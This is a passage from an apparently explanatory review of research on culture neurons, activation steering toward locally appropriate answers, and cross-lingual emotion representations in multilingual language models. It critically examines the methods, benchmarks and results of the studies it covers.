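Instead of crossing language with country, Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to subtract one from the other. They studied four models with 7–12 billion parameters in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian:

1. Measure how often each neuron is active on Wikipedia text in each language.
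2. Divide these rates by their sum, giving shares p, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p.
3. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons.
4. Repeat the steps on cultural texts, including proverbs, survey answers and examples of direct and indirect refusals, to find culture neurons.
5. Remove each language's neurons from the set for the matching culture. The remainder are "pure" culture neurons.

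For example, suppose a neuron is active on 30% of Danish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages. Its share is 0.75 for Danish and 0.05 for each of the others. Its entropy is 0.96, compared with a maximum of 1.79 for a neuron that is equally active in all six languages.

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained after the subtraction. Namazifard and Galke then set each group of neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting cultural text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

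| Neurons switched off | Damage to text from the same culture |
|---|---|
| All culture neurons | Largest |
| Pure culture neurons | About 76% of the damage from all culture neurons |
| Language neurons, or neurons in both sets | Smaller |
| Random neurons | Almost none |

Text from the other cultures was hardly affected, so the neurons matter for something specific, but it is less clear that this is culture. The Danish cultural texts appear to be mostly in Danish, and they differ from Wikipedia in style as well as subject. A neuron for Danish slang would be active on them and rarely on Wikipedia, so the subtraction would not remove it. The subtraction would also miss a neuron that fell just short of the 1% cutoff for language. Testing the neurons on English texts about Denmark and Danish texts about China would show whether they respond to the culture or the language.

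Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons common to all six cultures, but their method could hardly have found any, because it selects neurons with low entropy, and a neuron that responds equally to all six has the highest possible entropy. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) selected neurons differently and found culture-general ones. Suppressing them lowered accuracy on cultural questions, even in categories not used to select them.

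Those neurons were mostly in early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke's were in late ones. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found clusters in early to middle layers, in models that process images as well as text. Where researchers find culture neurons seems to depend on how they select them.

### Steering between generic and local answers

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can have local knowledge that the prompt's language alone doesn't bring out. For example, when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green, it answered "green". On the paper's test questions, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 35 percentage points more often when prompted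 in English with the country named than when prompted in the local language without it.

To steer the model towards local answers, the researchers subtracted its mean activation on ordinary prompts from its mean activation on prompts that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Both sets of prompts were in the same language, so the subtraction removed the language offset. Subtracting activations on English prompts from activations on their translations, which keeps the offset, worked less well. Vectors computed from English prompts also increased local answers in other languages.

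They then averaged the vectors for all cultures except the one being tested. The table shows the share of local answers for each country when the prompts were in that country's language.

| Country | No steering | Average of other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Country named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 69% | 74% | 86% |
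| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 91% |
| United States | 60% | 66% | 74% | 90% |

Each question offered two answers, one of them American, so the average vector might only represent "not American". But in the last row, other countries' vectors made American answers more common, which is evidence against this. The vector seems partly to represent "answer for the place this language suggests". A direction can therefore be shared between languages and still produce different answers in each.

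Naming the country worked better than steering on these questions, but it made open-ended stories more alike and, according to a language model judge, more stereotyped. Steering reduced both problems.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used sparse-autoencoder features that distinguished statements about 22 countries to steer responses toward a target culture. When a prompt named no country, 60% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were closest to the US or UK profile. Judges compared steered responses with responses to prompts that named the country, and found the steered ones more faithful to the target culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. For Egypt, naming the country worked better than steering.

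The features include one for olive oil, which is common to Mediterranean countries, and one for tea. These are topics people associate with a country, which is different from what its inhabitants value. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one culture hides differences within it and that strong steering could produce caricatures.

### Comparison with human data

A difference between two languages' directions is more likely to be cultural if speakers of those languages differ in the same way. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) tested this with 200 emotion words each in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. For each of three models, they averaged each word's activations over up to 20 personal stories, then connected the words by cosine similarity.

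The human reference was a 2019 study in which Jackson and colleagues compared which emotions share a word in each of thousands of languages. The networks for the three European languages fitted the Indo-European pattern, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, better than the Mandarin network did (p = 0.011–0.031, depending on the model). But Mandarin was the only Sino-Tibetan language included, so the result may reflect something else about Mandarin.

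"Frustration" is a more specific test, because people treat the English word as close to anger but its French and Spanish counterparts as closer to sadness. The models matched this in English, where the five nearest words included "angry", and in Spanish, where the nearest words included "discouraged" and "distressed". French was less clear, because "furious" was among the five nearest words in every model.

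Much of the apparent difference between the four languages came from a general similarity between words of the same language, not from emotion. When Ries and colleagues grouped all 800 words by similarity, only 13–27% of translation pairs fell in the same group in the middle layers. After they removed the extra similarity between words of the same language, this rose to 61–81%, compared with 16–21% by chance. A comparison that skips this step could mistake a general effect of language for a cultural difference in emotion.

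The models may also give Spanish words the connotations of their English translations. The activations for Spanish words predicted English speakers' ratings of how pleasant the translations are better than they predicted Spanish speakers' ratings of the original words. This did not hold for Mandarin.

Belay and colleagues collected human judgements of events instead of words. Their benchmark, CuLEmo, contains 400 situations, such as not tipping a waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries judged how someone would feel, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Agreement between the majority labels of two countries ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (for example, Germany and the United Arab Emirates).

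These figures are hard to interpret because the German label was "neutral" for 87% of events and the Emirati label for 58%. If the two were unrelated, both would be neutral for about 50% of events (0.87 × 0.58), so an agreement of 55% is little better than chance. The 87% might reflect German culture or only how the annotators used the label. It also distorts the models' scores, since a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 87% of the time for Germany, while the best model reached 72% with German prompts.

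CuLEmo is more useful for separating the effects of language and country. When the prompt named Ethiopia, GPT-4 matched the Ethiopian labels 54% of the time in English and 29% in Amharic. The country and the labels were the same in both languages, so the drop comes from the language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's match rate was only 2 points lower in Amharic than in English.

Belay and colleagues also write that naming the country helped considerably, and that GPT-4 gained 21 points in Hindi. But in their tables, GPT-4's score in Hindi falls from 41% to 40%, and the average gain over ten models and five languages is only about 1 point.

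### When a direction should be uniform

The case for uniformity is strongest where the right answer is the same everywhere. A request for help with poisoning someone is equally harmful in Amharic and English, so Amharic speakers should get the same protection as English speakers. Culture is also a poor explanation for most of the measured gaps in safety, since rewriting harmful prompts to suit local speakers hardly changed the prompts' directions. A language-specific difference need not reflect the speakers' culture either. For instance, the unusual Chinese persona direction may come from a developer's training choices.

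Attempts to preserve cultural differences can also preserve stereotypes. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than survey answers from Japan would predict.

Making a model more uniform across languages can harm its answers to questions like the emergency number, which depend on the country. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, trained Gemma 3 12B with methods that make its activations or answers more alike across languages. The method that reduced local knowledge most raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions in six languages by 1.9 points but lowered it by 3.4 points on BLEnD, a test of local knowledge. In a less strongly aligned version, steering towards English helped general knowledge most at layer 20 of 48, while steering towards local answers worked best at layer 28. Combining the two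 improved both scores, but it did not fully undo the loss of local knowledge in the more strongly aligned versions.

If the languages with the most training text have the most influence on the shared space, making the others conform to it will mostly move them towards English. For example, if a Spanish word for frustration is closer to sadness than the English word is, it would count as a slightly wrong translation.

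However, the loss on BLEnD depends partly on how the test defines a correct answer, and a model that scored higher would be worse for many users. Han and colleagues removed the country from each question and counted the answer for Spain as correct in Spanish, so a model that answered for Mexico would have lost points.

Holding the language fixed and changing the country, as a crossed design allows, suggests a more useful rule. If the right answer stays the same, as with the poison, the direction and its threshold should be the same across languages. If the answer changes, as with the emergency number or cannabis, it should follow the country, not the language. The model can still use one truth direction for both countries if it has identified which country the claim is about. When it hasn't, it can output a clarifying question or both answers.

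Values are harder, because people in the same country disagree. CuLEmo asks how someone would feel if their parents arranged a marriage for them without their input. The majority answer was anger in the US and the United Arab Emirates and neutral in the other four countries, but GPT-4 predicted anger for all six, missing the difference between countries. Predicting "neutral" for every Indian user would still be wrong for the Indians who would be angry.
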